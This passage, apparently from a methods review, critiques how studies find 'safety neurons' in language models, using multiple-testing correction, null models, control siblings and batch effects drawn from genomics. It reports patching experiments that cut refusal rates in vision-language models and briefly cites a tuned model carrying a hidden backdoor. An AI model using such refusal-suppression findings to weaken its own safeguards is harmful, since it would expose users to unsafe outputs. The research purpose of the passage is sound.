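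Quake and Südhof replied that they had left out the correction to avoid "overlooking genuine effects by making the criteria for significance overly stringent". The computational biologist Lior Pachter pointed out that they had used the correction in similar papers, including one published in *Nature* just after the memory study. Timothy O'Leary, a Cambridge neuroscientist not involved in the dispute, told The Transmitter that it would be unfair to dismiss all the results and reckless to believe them all. He also warned that overly cautious statistics can waste resources by causing researchers to miss leads. A relaxed threshold is easier to defend when the results are used only to choose what to investigate next, and Quake's team did follow up some genes with a different technique. Concluding that particular neurons produce refusal requires stronger evidence than passing a relaxed threshold.

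Mukamel and Yu also objected that the study treated cells from the same mouse as independent samples. When they pooled each mouse's cells, they again found no significant genes after correction. This result is weak evidence, because with so few mice the test was almost certain to find none. *Beyond differential expression* (Jiang, Wang and Li, 2026), an independent reanalysis of one of the neuron types, lists four mice in the fear group and seven in the other. There are only 330 ways to choose four mice out of eleven, so the smallest two-sided p-value a rank test can produce is 2/330, or about 0.006. With the 3,574 genes in this analysis, Benjamini–Hochberg would report nothing unless at least 434 genes separated the two groups of mice perfectly.

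Jiang and colleagues therefore tried two more sensitive methods, which assume a particular statistical distribution for gene activity. edgeR found nothing, but DESeq2 reported 43 genes at an FDR of 5%. When they shuffled the labels of the eleven mice at random, DESeq2 often reported as many genes or more, even though shuffled labels have nothing to do with memory. The 43 genes came from a poor fit between the assumed distribution and the data. Shuffling would also be an easy check for any model comparison whose p-values rest on an assumed distribution.

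In their defense, Sun and colleagues had also reported significant genes within a panel of 56. But they had chosen this panel from the same data, by the size of the change, and Jiang and colleagues found that correction was ineffective on it. An example with neurons shows why. If 352,256 neurons do not differ at all, about 17,600 will still have p-values below 0.05. Benjamini–Hochberg applied to those alone reports every one of them, because the largest p-value is below 0.05 and the threshold for the last rank is exactly 0.05. The q-value method does even worse, because no p-values remain above 0.5 and it therefore estimates the share of true nulls as zero. Anyone who ranks neurons by their change score and then tests the top of the list on the same prompts makes this mistake.

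Narrowing the list is fine when the candidates come from other data. *Transcriptional Analysis of Savings Memory Suggests Forgetting is Due to Retrieval Failure* started from 1,259 gene transcripts that an earlier experiment had linked to memory. When these were tested on their own in a new experiment, 972 passed at an FDR of 5%. Only 148 of them passed in a screen of all 26,091 transcripts on the array, partly because the correction for multiple testing was larger. A safety study could do the same by selecting neurons on one set of prompts, or better, on one pair of trained models, and testing them on another.

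The reanalysis of the mouse data found no significant difference in any gene's average activity, but 169 genes differed significantly in how variable their activity was, at an FDR of 5%. Many of these genes have known roles in memory. Jiang and colleagues had to run the variability test on 70 individual cells because each mouse contributed too few, so the objection about dependent cells applies here too. The result still held when they left out one mouse at a time. Safety training could similarly make the activations of some neurons in a language model vary more around the same average, and a test of averages would miss those neurons.

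### Correlated neurons

Neurons in the same layer read the same residual stream, so their activations are correlated. This correlation leaves the expected number of false positives at 17,600 but makes the actual number vary more between sets of prompts. One set might produce 2,000 and another 60,000, because an unusual batch of text shifts thousands of neurons together. Bonferroni's guarantee holds however the tests are correlated. Benjamini–Hochberg's holds for independent tests and for some kinds of positive correlation, but neurons may not meet either condition.

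Benjamini and Daniel Yekutieli found a version that works under any dependence between the tests. It divides every threshold by 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/*m*. For ten tests this sum is 2.9, and the same two neurons in the table pass as with Bonferroni. For 352,256 tests the sum is 13.3, which makes the thresholds much stricter to guard against a worst case that may never occur.

Madras and colleagues use a different tool, the e-value. This is a measure of evidence whose average is at most 1 when the null hypothesis is true, so a large value counts against the null. The e-value form of Benjamini–Hochberg reports the *k* largest e-values, for the largest *k* that satisfies

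$$\frac{k\,E_{(k)}}{m} \ge \frac{1}{\alpha},$$

and it also holds under any dependence. They applied it to automated methods in which a language model proposes hypotheses about another model's behavior. Without it, between 40% and 95% of the reported behaviors were false. With it, the FDR fell to about the target of 10%, but the methods also made 36% fewer true discoveries on average. The loss can be larger. If one converts the ten p-values in the table to e-values with their formula, the plain version of the procedure reports none of them.

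The number *m* also has to include every hypothesis the researchers tested. If a team scores attention heads, neurons and whole layers but reports only the neurons because they gave the clearest result, a correction based only on the number of neurons leaves out the other tests.

A permutation test accounts for correlation among neurons without a worst-case formula. For each prompt, a program tosses a coin and, on heads, swaps the two models' activations for all neurons at once. This removes any consistent difference between the models but keeps the correlations among neurons. The program then computes every neuron's test statistic, records the largest, and repeats the process a thousand times. A neuron whose real statistic exceeds 95% of these maxima passes with the same guarantee as under Bonferroni, usually at a less strict threshold. Using the maximum also takes much less computing. With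 *B* shuffles, the smallest possible p-value for a single neuron is 1/(*B* + 1), so reaching the Bonferroni threshold neuron by neuron would take about seven million shuffles. The permutation test covers only the variation between prompts, so it can't show whether a second training run would change the same neurons.

### Sparsity that comes from the threshold

Many studies of safety neurons don't run a test at all. They keep a fixed number of top-ranked neurons, or those that lie a certain distance above the average, and neither rule has an error rate. Meng, Hindriks and colleagues (2026), in *SEAL*, compare activations on harmful and benign prompts within one model. If Δ*a* is a neuron's difference in activation, they call it safety-critical when

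$$\frac{|\Delta a_j| - \mu_\Delta}{\sigma_\Delta} > 2,$$

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the differences.

Suppose the differences are pure Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1. Their absolute values then have a mean of 0.80 and a standard deviation of 0.60, so the cut falls at 2.0, and 4.5% of the neurons exceed it. The share would be 5.0% if the absolute differences followed an exponential distribution and 3.7% if they followed a standard lognormal one. Cantelli's inequality limits the share to 20% for any data, so even if safety training changed every neuron in a network, the rule would mark at most a fifth of them. If all the differences were a thousand times smaller, the rule would select the same neurons, because μ and σ would shrink by the same factor.

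Citing earlier work, Meng and colleagues put the typical share of safety neurons at 1% to 3%. Their rule would select a larger share than this from noise alone, so the figure can't be evidence that safety is sparse. This hardly matters for their own purpose, which is to shield the selected neurons from further training, because shielding a few irrelevant ones does little harm. It becomes a problem when a later paper quotes the percentage as a fact about how models work.

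Fixed counts, such as Chen and colleagues' 20,000 neurons, have the same defect. Their patching result is better evidence for sparsity, but it also needs a comparison, because a small share of neurons may account for most of the difference between any two models. Safety would be unusually sparse if patching the top 5% of neurons for refusal closed more of the gap between models than patching the top 5% for, say, a change in writing style.

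### Testing candidates one by one in vision-language models

*Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?*, the study of ten vision-language models, gives each candidate neuron a p-value, so it is a good test of how far multiple-testing methods can support a localization claim.

The researchers gave each model 900 harmful and 900 ordinary text queries. They kept the harmful ones that the model refused and the ordinary ones that it answered, so the labels reflect the model's behavior as well as the topic. For each neuron, they computed the difference in average activation between the two groups, in standard deviations, and gave it the sign of the neuron's weight in a simple classifier. They standardized these scores within each layer and kept the neurons more than three standard deviations from the layer's mean. About 1,800 to 2,300 of the roughly one million neurons in each model passed.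 If the scores were Gaussian noise, about 2,700 in a million would pass, so the number of neurons on the shortlist is not evidence that any of them matter. That evidence has to come from the next step.

In that step they patched the candidates and 300 control neurons one at a time, using 250 harmful queries, and measured the drop in the probability of opening with a stock refusal. If Δ̄ is a candidate's average drop, its test statistic and p-value are

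$$Z = \frac{\bar\Delta - \mu_{\mathrm{ctrl}}}{\sigma_{\mathrm{ctrl}}}, \qquad p = 1 - \Phi(Z),$$

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the drops among the controls, and Φ is the cumulative distribution function of a standard Gaussian. They then applied Benjamini–Hochberg at 0.05. Because other neurons can compensate for a silenced one, they repeated the entire search twice with the confirmed neurons held at their average on safe queries. The last two columns below show the change in the refusal rate, in percentage points, after patching all confirmed neurons together.

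| Model | Confirmed in rounds 1, 2, 3 | Held-out queries, same sources | Queries from another dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 76, 22, 7 | −21.0 | −16.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 34, 10, 4 | −33.0 | −21.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 55, 26, 11 | −15.5 | −7.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 50, 10, 13 | −14.5 | −4.5 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 67, 30, 3 | −9.0 | −7.5 |
| Qwen3.5-9B-Thinking | 50, 55, 25 | −9.0 | −7.5 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 60, 11, 11 | −21.0 | −15.0 |
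| InternVL3.5-14B | 43, 21, 13 | −18.5 | −11.5 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 64, 29, 30 | −17.5 | −2.0 |
| GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking | 40, 1, 10 | −29.5 | −8.0 |

The average is 88 neurons per model, less than 0.01% of the total. Refusals fell in every model and on both sets of queries, with little damage to general ability. Accuracy on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, changed by at most 0.3 points in the seven models with results. So the lists do contain neurons that affect refusal, but it is harder to say whether only 5% of the entries are false.

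The researchers patched the 500 highest-ranked candidates in each round, a number given only in a table of settings in the appendix. At least 1,300 neurons that had passed the screen therefore went untested in the first round. Three rounds of 500 can confirm at most 1,500 neurons, or 0.15% of a million, however widely the refusal mechanism is spread through the model.

With 500 tests, the first Benjamini–Hochberg threshold is 0.0001, but 300 controls can't support a p-value that small by themselves. Without further assumptions, the smallest p-value they can give is about 1/301, or 0.0033, when a candidate beats every control. (Janik and Sankaran's p-value was also limited by the number of controls. It was the share of random directions that scored as high as the candidate, so it could be exactly zero.) Any p-value below 0.0033 depends on the assumption that the controls' effects follow a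 Gaussian curve far beyond the observed range.

Such effects could easily have a heavier tail than a Gaussian, if patching most neurons has almost no effect and patching a few has a large one. For a Gaussian, the probability of a *Z* above 3.72 is 0.0001. For Student's t-distribution with three degrees of freedom, scaled to the same standard deviation, it is about 0.0038. Among 500 irrelevant candidates, the expected number above 3.72 therefore rises from 0.05 to about two.

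With p-values based on ranks alone, Benjamini–Hochberg would confirm nothing unless at least 34 candidates beat all 300 controls, since 34 × 0.0001 is the first threshold above 1/301, the smallest possible p-value. Every first-round count in the table is 34 or higher, so the first-round results might hold without the Gaussian assumption. Only one of the twenty later counts reaches 34. The other nineteen total 287 neurons, a third of all those confirmed, and probably depend on the assumed Gaussian tail. Somewhat more neurons may have passed the statistical test than the table shows, because the classifier and the patching also had to agree in sign. The direct remedy is to patch 9,999 controls instead of 300, which would raise the number of patched runs per round from 200,000 to about 2.6 million.

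The stated 5% FDR applies to each round separately because the researchers corrected each round on its own. This guarantees an FDR of at most 15% for the three rounds combined, although the true figure is probably much closer to 5%. The 5% also depends on the controls, which the researchers drew from neurons that had failed the screen. Setting a neuron to its safe average barely changes it if its averages on harmful and safe queries are nearly the same, so these controls may be too easy to beat.

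Even a correct p-value applies only to the kind of data and outcome tested. The researchers ran the same search with harmful images and confirmed 40 neurons across all ten models, only one of them in Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Patching that neuron cut refusals by 40 points on held-out images from the same collection and by zero on a different benchmark. The neuron is probably not a statistical fluke, but it seems to respond to something specific to the collection. The text neurons have a related weakness, because the test measured only the first token of a refusal. When the researchers patched them in Qwen3.5-9B on a separate set of harmful queries, the drop in refusals as rated by a judge model was only 9% as large as the drop counted by keywords, so the neurons in that model mostly control stock phrases.

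### Knockoffs for learned features

A researcher can construct a control for each component instead of using other neurons as controls. Enkhbayar (2025) does this in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* for features from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. The paper uses Pythia-70M, which is tiny by current standards, on the task of telling positive movie reviews from negative ones.

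The dictionary for the chosen layer has 32,768 features, and Enkhbayar kept the 512 with the highest average activation on 4,096 sentences. Choosing them from the same data is harmless, unlike in the mouse study, because the choice ignored the review labels. For each feature, a program then generates a *knockoff* without using the labels. The knockoff is an artificial variable that has the same correlations with the other features as the original. A regression predicts the label from all 1,024 variables. Each feature's statistic *W* is the size of its coefficient minus the size of its knockoff's.

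If a feature adds nothing to the prediction, it and its knockoff are interchangeable, and *W* is as likely to be negative as positive. The number of strongly negative values therefore estimates how many strongly positive ones are due to chance. Let *n*₊ be the number of features with a *W* of at least *t*, and *n*₋ the number with a *W* of −*t* or below. The method picks the smallest threshold *t* for which

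$$\frac{1 + n_-}{n_+} \le 0.1.$$

The threshold was 0.158, and 129 features exceeded it. The formula implies that at most 11 features had a *W* of −0.158 or below.

This approach needs no p-values and copes with correlated features, which makes it attractive for neural networks. But it requires knockoffs that are interchangeable with the originals, and Enkhbayar drew them from a Gaussian distribution. These features are never negative and often zero. One of the top ten was active on only 5% of inputs, and a Gaussian copy of it would be negative on a large share of inputs. The regression could exploit this mismatch, so the 10% target is approximate at best. Enkhbayar also suggests that researchers could report "at most 10%" of the 129 discoveries as false, but the target applies to an average over repetitions and doesn't limit the false share of any one list. The knockoffs are also random,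 and the paper uses a single seed, so it's unclear how many of the 129 features a second draw would select.

Some of the other 383 features may be informative, although Enkhbayar describes them as noise. The test measures whether a feature adds information once all the others are available, so two features that carry the same information can each appear useless. That would be a serious drawback in studying refusal if several components can do the same job. Selection also shows only that a feature is associated with the label, as Enkhbayar acknowledges, and a feature can track sentiment without influencing what the model writes.

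The method would be difficult to scale up to a comparison of two models. It requires estimating the correlations among all the features, and Enkhbayar's version needs more texts than features for those estimates to be stable. A single layer of Llama-2-7B has 11,008 MLP neurons, while Chen and colleagues scored neurons on 200 prompts.

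## Choosing a null hypothesis and control models

Two models with different training probably differ at least slightly in almost every neuron. A null hypothesis of "no difference" is then almost always false, leaving almost no false discoveries for FDR control to limit. Suppose a neuron's activation differs between the models by an average of 2% of the standard deviation of that difference across prompts. With 200 prompts, the test statistic is about 0.3, too small to distinguish from noise. With 100,000 prompts, it is 6.3, which passes even the Bonferroni threshold of 5.3 for Llama-2-7B. Given enough prompts, Benjamini–Hochberg would correctly report almost all 352,256 neurons as different. To get a list of neurons related to refusal, a researcher has to test a different null hypothesis.

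### Minimum-effect tests

Geneticists have the same problem when two groups differ strongly. *From reads to genes to pathways*, a guide to analyzing gene activity, compares mammary cells from pregnant and lactating mice and finds more than 5,000 genes that differ. It then narrows the list by testing whether each gene's activity changed by more than a factor of 1.5.

This kind of test comes from McCarthy and Smyth (2009), in *Testing significance relative to a fold-change threshold is a TREAT*. If β is the true change, they replace the null hypothesis β = 0 with |β| ≤ τ, where τ is the smallest change worth knowing about. For an estimated change *x* with standard error *s*, *Topconfects*, a later software package, writes their p-value as

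$$p = 1 - F\left(\frac{|x| - \tau}{s}\right) + 1 - F\left(\frac{|x| + \tau}{s}\right),$$

where *F* is the cumulative distribution function of the t-distribution. This is the probability of an estimate at least as large as |*x*|, in either direction, if the true change is exactly τ. With τ = 0 it reduces to the ordinary t-test.

Suppose τ is 10% and two neurons both appear to change by 12%, one with a standard error of 0.5 percentage points and the other with 3. Testing whether each change exceeds τ gives p-values of about 0.00003 and 0.25. Both neurons would pass the two thresholds of a volcano plot, because even the second neuron's change is above 10% and four standard errors from zero. According to *edgeR v4*, a paper on a current genomics program, such double thresholds favor genes with low activity and can fail to control the FDR. In a language model, they would probably favor neurons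 that are barely active.

McCarthy and Smyth tested their minimum-effect test on 1,000 simulated experiments with 15,000 genes and two samples per group. The probability that a gene with a worthwhile change ranked above one without was 0.997 for their test, 0.992 for the moderated t-statistic and 0.953 for the ordinary t-statistic. Ranking by the size of the change alone also gave 0.997. The minimum-effect test therefore hardly improves the ranking, and its main advantage is that it provides an error rate.

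The method requires choosing a value for τ. Geneticists have conventions, such as a factor of 1.5 or 2, but nobody knows how much a neuron's activation has to change before refusal changes. *Topconfects* avoids this choice by ranking genes by the largest threshold that each gene's change significantly exceeds.

Neither version shows why a neuron changed. Given enough prompts, a minimum-effect test will report every neuron whose true change exceeds τ, including those that changed because of tone or answer length. *Watch the Weights* (2025) measured, prompt by prompt, how far a middle layer's activations moved between a base model and its tuned version, which had received both safety training and a hidden backdoor. The backdoor produced the larger differences in some tuned models and the safety training did in others, so size alone couldn't separate the two.

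### Estimating the null from the data

Another option is to look for neurons that differ from the bulk of the neurons. Efron (2008), in *Microarrays, Empirical Bayes and the Two-Groups Model*, does this for genes. He converts each gene's result into a z-value, which should follow a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 if the gene doesn't differ between the groups. He then fits a Gaussian with mean δ₀ and standard deviation σ₀ to the center of the histogram of all z-values and uses this *empirical null* in place of the theoretical one. For this fit, he assumes that most z-values near zero belong to uninteresting genes. He also assumes that these genes make up at least 90% of the total.

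The choice of null can reverse a study's result. In a comparison of seven breast cancer patients with a BRCA1 mutation and eight with a BRCA2 mutation, 107 genes were significant under the theoretical null and none under the empirical null, using Benjamini–Hochberg at an FDR of 10%. The z-values had a standard deviation of about 1.5, so a z-value of 4 was less unusual than the theoretical null implied. In a comparison of four men with HIV and four without, switching to the empirical null increased the count from 22 genes to 180, because the central peak of the z-values was narrower than the theoretical null predicts.

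Efron suggests that unmeasured differences between the patients, such as age and general health, may be one reason the histogram in the cancer study is wide. Shuffling the patients' labels didn't reveal the problem, because the shuffled data gave z-values with a standard deviation of 1. A permutation test that swaps two language models' activations has the same weakness, because it can only show that some difference exists, not what caused it.

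An empirical null can also work when effects are never exactly zero. Efron simulated 3,000 cases in which 90% of the true effects were clustered around zero and 10% were around 2.5. The empirical null separated the two groups almost as well as a calculation that used the true distribution, while the theoretical null was far off.

Comparing two trained models resembles this simulation, but the assumptions are harder to defend. If safety training works through a small change in most neurons, as the DPO results of Yang, Sondej and colleagues suggest, the center of the histogram contains part of the effect, and the empirical null would classify that part as uninteresting. With many prompts, little noise also remains, so the histogram mainly shows real differences, which need not follow a Gaussian curve. *Conformalized Multiple Testing under Unknown Null Distribution with Symmetric Errors* (2025)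 drops the Gaussian assumption and requires only symmetry.

The method used to fit the null also matters. *Simultaneous Hypothesis Testing Using Internal Negative Controls with An Application to Proteomics* (2023) reports between 102 and 240 discoveries from one set of protein data, depending on which Gaussian null was used. Efron's method produced well-behaved p-values on the negative controls, which are measurements that the treatment should not affect. Researchers cannot be certain that any given neuron has no role in refusal, but they can build whole networks that lack the mechanism they are looking for and use those as controls.

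### Random networks as a null

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis that didn't correct for multiple tests found brain regions whose activity predicted the emotions in the pictures. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test on BERT, an older language model, after replacing all its trained weights with random ones. They fed it 300 sentences from movie reviews and looked for directions in each layer that correlated with whether the review was positive. Some directions correlated at an uncorrected p-value below 0.05, and a simple classifier trained on the activations also predicted sentiment better than chance.

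A correction for multiple tests would remove the correlations, as Méloux and colleagues note. They consider other cases harder, in which an effect is large compared with chance but ordinary for a random network. Their remedy is to run the same analysis on *B* randomized networks and compute

$$\hat{p} = \frac{1 + \text{number of randomized networks that score at least as high as the real one}}{B + 1}.$$

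Every layer of the trained BERT predicted sentiment far better than guessing, but none did significantly better than 100 randomized versions of the network. For parts of speech, only the middle layers did significantly better than the random versions. Much of the information is already in the words themselves, and it survives a pass through random layers. In a third test, training had added information, as the later layers of Pythia-160M, a small language model, encoded the locations of places clearly better than versions with random layers on top of the trained word embeddings.

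Méloux and colleagues distinguish four ways an explanation can fail, all of which apply to safety neurons. The first is estimation error, for example when another sample of prompts would give a different list of neurons. The second is misspecification, where even the best explanation of the permitted kind fits poorly. This would happen if no small set of neurons could reproduce the model's refusals. The third is non-identifiability, where several incompatible explanations fit equally well. In their smallest example, two nodes each copy the input, and the output is on if either node is on. Either node alone then explains the behavior perfectly, and preferring the smaller explanation doesn't help because the two are the same size. The fourth is a mismatch between what a researcher measured and what they claim, such as measuring a change in activation and claiming that the neuron produces refusal.

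Standard statistical methods address estimation error, and suitable null models address much of the mismatch. Besides random weights, Méloux and colleagues propose reinitializing single blocks, randomly rotating a layer's activations, shuffling labels, and using partly trained versions of the model. They call correcting dead-salmon results "a low bar" because it does not resolve non-identifiability.

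### Testing circuits against random circuits

The closest precedent that Méloux and colleagues cite is a set of tests for circuits, which are small subnetworks thought to perform a particular task. In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) examined six circuits. Two came from networks that programmers had built by hand, so the correct circuit was known. The other four, which researchers had found in trained transformers, continue a repeated sequence ("induction"), pick the right name in a sentence with two people, choose a later year, and complete the documentation of a Python function.

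Shi and colleagues use three strict tests to check whether a circuit is ideal. An ideal circuit performs as well as the full model, leaves no information about the task in the rest of the model when it is removed, and has no superfluous connections. Both hand-built circuits passed all three tests. Of the other four, the induction circuit passed the second and third, the Python circuit passed only the third, and two passed none. About half of the connections in the circuit for years could be removed without loss. The null hypothesis is that the circuit is ideal, so a circuit passes when the data fail to contradict this, which is more likely with a small dataset. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure how often the first two tests miss a flawed circuit.

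More lenient tests compare a circuit with 100 random ones. Removing any of the four discovered circuits did more damage than removing a random circuit of the same size from the rest of the network. When the random circuits could come from anywhere in the network, including the circuit under test, removing the Python circuit no longer did clearly more damage than removing a random one. The result of a patching experiment similarly depends on which random neurons serve as the comparison.

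### A control sibling

For this comparison, a *control sibling* is a better null than a random network or random circuit. It is a model tuned from the same starting point by the same recipe, but on data without safety content, so it better represents a model that has had everything except safety training. *PhysSAE* (2026) did something similar while searching for physical concepts inside networks that solve differential equations. Its null set contained five untrained networks and 15 or more trained on other equations. *PhysSAE* ran the same analysis on all of them and counted a result only if it exceeded the 95th percentile of the null set. Shuffling the data was useless as a null because it destroyed the smoothness of the concepts, and every concept passed easily.

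For the comparison by Chen and colleagues, a researcher would take the SFT model and run DPO with (IA)³ on about 42,500 pairs of harmless questions and answers. The next step is to compute every neuron's change score between the SFT model and this control sibling, on the same text as for the safety-tuned model. At any threshold *t*, a rough estimate of the share of the list that tuning on any such data would produce is

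$$\frac{\text{number of neurons with } S_i^{\mathrm{control}} \ge t}{\text{number of neurons with } S_i^{\mathrm{safety}} \ge t}.$$

If 20,000 neurons exceeded 0.035 in the safety comparison and 12,000 did in the control comparison, the estimated false discovery rate would be 60%. The control model has to differ from the SFT model about as much as the safety-tuned model does. If it differs less, its scores will be lower and the safety list will look more specific to safety than it is.

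Dividing a neuron's safety score by its control score also deals with activation size. Under the approximation used earlier, each score is |*g* − 1| times the neuron's usual activation, which cancels:

$$\frac{S_i^{\mathrm{safety}}}{S_i^{\mathrm{control}}} \approx \frac{|g_i^{\mathrm{safety}} - 1|}{|g_i^{\mathrm{control}} - 1|}.$$

The ratio becomes unstable when the control barely changed a neuron, so averaging over several control siblings is better. Nineteen siblings would allow a p-value as low as 0.05 for a single neuron. Correcting for 352,256 tests would require far more, but counts pooled over all neurons need fewer siblings. Training these siblings seems manageable, since Chen and colleagues report about 1,000 GPU-hours for their experiments, which included several training runs on three models.

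A control sibling can still affect safety, because tuning on harmless data often weakens refusal. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) found that such tuning left the model's internal refusal signal intact but strengthened a competing signal for compliance, mainly through changes in the last layers. *DataShield* (2026) likewise found that tuned models still distinguished harmful from harmless requests but were more inclined to comply. Because the change score ignores direction, a neuron that safety training pushes toward refusal and harmless tuning pushes toward compliance would score high in both comparisons and be wrongly dismissed. Researchers should therefore also compare the signs of the changes and check how often the control sibling refuses.

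The controls differ in what they can rule out:

| Control | What a result that beats it rules out | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| Randomized weights | The method finds such a result in any network, or in the words alone | Any kind of training would produce it |
| Second training seed | The result comes from the random choices of one run | The recipe or the data produce the same irrelevant changes in every run |
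| Control sibling | Tuning by this recipe produces it whatever the data | The safety data differ from the control data in style or topic, and the neuron responds to that |

For a model tuned with (IA)³, researchers can also randomize just the tuning by shuffling the multiplier changes among the neurons in each layer and recomputing the scores. If mostly the same neurons still ranked at the top, the original ranking would depend more on activation size than on what the model learned.

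### Seven preference datasets

Chen and colleagues used a similar design to study why safety training makes models less helpful. They ran the same preference tuning on seven datasets: two for safety, two for helpfulness, two for reasoning and one for extracting information from text. They ranked the neurons for each dataset and compared the rankings. In Llama-2-7B, the safety and helpfulness rankings correlated strongly with one another, while the reasoning and information extraction rankings correlated much less with them.

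Around 15,000 neurons were on both the safety list and the helpfulness list. If each list had 20,000 entries, chance would produce an overlap of about 1,100 in Llama-2-7B. With the helpfulness model as a control sibling, three-quarters of the "safety neurons" would not count as specific to safety.

A control sibling tests whether a neuron is specific to safety, but a neuron that fails this test may still influence refusal. Chen and colleagues copied the shared neurons' activations from the helpfulness model into the safety model. In Llama-2-7B, this raised the helpfulness score by 9.3 points and the harm score by 9.7. Copying in the other direction lowered them by 3.5 and 12.9 points, respectively. The scores changed in the same directions in Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B. Chen and colleagues conclude that safety and helpfulness need different activations from the same neurons. The results would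 look much the same if these neurons were simply the ones through which this kind of tuning changes the model most, whatever the goal, but under either explanation they can influence refusal.

The low correlations with the reasoning rankings suggest that activation size is not the whole explanation, because all the models start from the same network and size alone would produce seven nearly identical rankings. But this evidence is weaker if Chen and colleagues scored each model on prompts from its own dataset, as they did for safety, because the prompts would then have differed as well as the training. A neuron that is very active on code may be much less active in a conversation, so the rankings could diverge even if they reflected only size.

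The amount of training differed too, with datasets ranging from 740 to 348,718 pairs. Chen and colleagues attribute odd results in Gemma-7B on the 740-pair safety set to insufficient training. The same problem could lower the correlations for the smaller of the two reasoning sets, which has only 984 pairs, but it is a less likely explanation for the other, which has 18,726. Training all seven models on the same number of pairs and scoring them on the same text would remove both problems.

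## Differences between the two models that are not about safety

A safety-tuned model and its unaligned counterpart usually differ in more than safety training, and the change score reflects every difference. Geneticists call an unwanted difference a *batch effect* when it comes from how the samples were produced or measured rather than the factor under study. A batch may be all the samples a laboratory measured in one week, or with one delivery of chemicals.

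### A gene study with two processing dates

In a 2007 *Nature Genetics* paper, Spielman and colleagues compared the activity of 4,197 genes in cell lines from people of European and Asian ancestry. They reported that about 26% of the genes differed at p < 10⁻⁵, a threshold strict enough to allow for the number of tests.

Akey, Biswas and colleagues (2007) argued in *On the design and analysis of gene expression studies in human populations* that Spielman's data implied an implausibly high share of differing genes. They estimated the share at 78% or more, using the whole distribution of p-values instead of a strict cutoff. Their own earlier study had found about 17% between people of European and African ancestry. To account for that study's smaller sample, they also drew random groups of eight people from Spielman's data 1,000 times, and the average share was still 43%.

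The raw data files contained their creation dates, which showed that the laboratory had measured the European samples mainly in 2003 and 2004, and all the Asian samples in 2005 and 2006. Akey and colleagues then repeated the analysis by year.

| Comparison | Estimated share of genes that differ |
|---|---|
| European and Asian samples | 78% |
| Samples from different years | 94% |
| European and Asian samples, adjusted for year | 0% |
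| European samples from different years | 79% |

The last row is the strongest evidence, because ancestry is constant there and 79% of the genes still differ by year. The 0% is weaker evidence, because ancestry and year almost coincide in these data, so adjusting for year also removes nearly all of any real difference between ancestries. Akey and colleagues claimed only that nobody could attribute the reported differences to ancestry from these data, not that every difference was a batch effect.

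Spielman and Cheung agreed in their reply that date and population were confounded. They conceded that the randomization by population described in their original paper "was not actually done". They defended their conclusions by citing another group's study and other results in their own paper.

### Why more data cannot separate group and batch

For a single gene or neuron, one can write the measured activity as

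$$y = \alpha + \beta g + \gamma b + \varepsilon,$$

where *g* is 0 or 1 depending on the group, *b* is 0 or 1 depending on the batch, and ε is noise. The effect of interest is β. If group and batch coincide, *g* equals *b* for every sample and the equation becomes *y* = α + (β + γ)*g* + ε. More samples give a more precise estimate of the sum β + γ, but say nothing about its parts. If the sum is 0.5, the data fit equally well with β = 0.5 and γ = 0 as with β = 0 and γ = 0.5.

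When group and batch overlap only partly, an estimate of β is possible but less precise. With *n* samples, its variance is

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\beta) = \frac{\sigma^2}{n\,s_g^2\,(1-r^2)},$$

where σ² is the variance of the noise, *s*g² is the variance of *g*, and *r* is the correlation between group and batch. At *r* = 0.9, a study needs about 5.3 times as many samples as it would at *r* = 0. At *r* = 1, the variance is infinite.

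A comparison of one safety-tuned model with one unaligned model has *r* = 1 for every difference between them. Adding prompts or correcting for the number of neurons tested does not change this, because every prompt runs through the same two models.

### Sources of batch effects in model comparisons

Chat models read conversations in a fixed format, the chat template, with special markers that show where the user's message ends and the answer begins. A base model may have seen these markers rarely or never. In *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) compared the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B to find learned features that only the chat version uses. About 40% of these features were active mainly on template markers. In another test, they ran the later layers of the chat model on the base model's activations, except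 at the template markers, where they kept the chat model's own. The resulting predictions were at least as close to the normal chat model's as when they instead added the more chat-specific half of the features at all positions.

A change score that includes the template positions will therefore favor components that read the template. Giving the base model plain text instead creates another problem, because the two models then process different inputs. Leaving the template positions out of the score is also risky. Minder and colleagues cite research in which refusal depends on information that the model gathers at these positions.

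Instruction tuning usually happens between the same two checkpoints as safety training, so the components that identify a request as something to answer change along with the components that produce refusals.

Two models that both answer a question can still differ in style. Yoon, Park and Ritter (2026), in *Who Pays More for Safety?*, compared four chat models with refusal-removed versions on harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a Python process. When both versions answered, a judge model often preferred one answer, mostly because it was more practical or more complete. Components that control the amount of detail could therefore rank high even if they play no role in refusal.

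The score also depends on the text the models read. If each model writes its own answer, one may apologize while the other gives instructions, and the score mostly compares neurons' responses to different words. Chen and colleagues avoided this by having both models read the SFT model's answers. But text written by one model is less typical of the other, so part of the difference in activation may reflect how unexpected the text is. Minder and colleagues found that, on answers written by the chat model, the base and chat models' predictions differed more than three times as much near the start of the answer as over the full answer. A score based on the first few tokens may therefore select different neurons than one based on 256 tokens. Scoring the neurons once on each model's answers and keeping those that rank high both times would remove some of the dependence on the choice of text.

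Uncensored versions made by further training have seen additional data with its own topics and tone. They may also come in a different numerical format. Many people run language models in bfloat16, a 16-bit format that keeps only eight significant binary digits and can represent only even numbers between 256 and 512. Suppose a researcher runs the same model twice, once in bfloat16 and once in a more precise format, and a neuron spikes to about 300 at one token in each of 200 answers. Rounding typically shifts such a value by about 0.6. Over 40,000 positions, this gives a change score of 0.04, which is above Chen and colleagues' cutoff of 0.035 even though the two models are identical. A simple check is to run one model through both setups, since every score should then be close to zero.

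Finally, Minder and colleagues observed larger activations overall in the chat model than in the base model. This difference can mislead even researchers who use benign prompts as a control.

### Difference in differences

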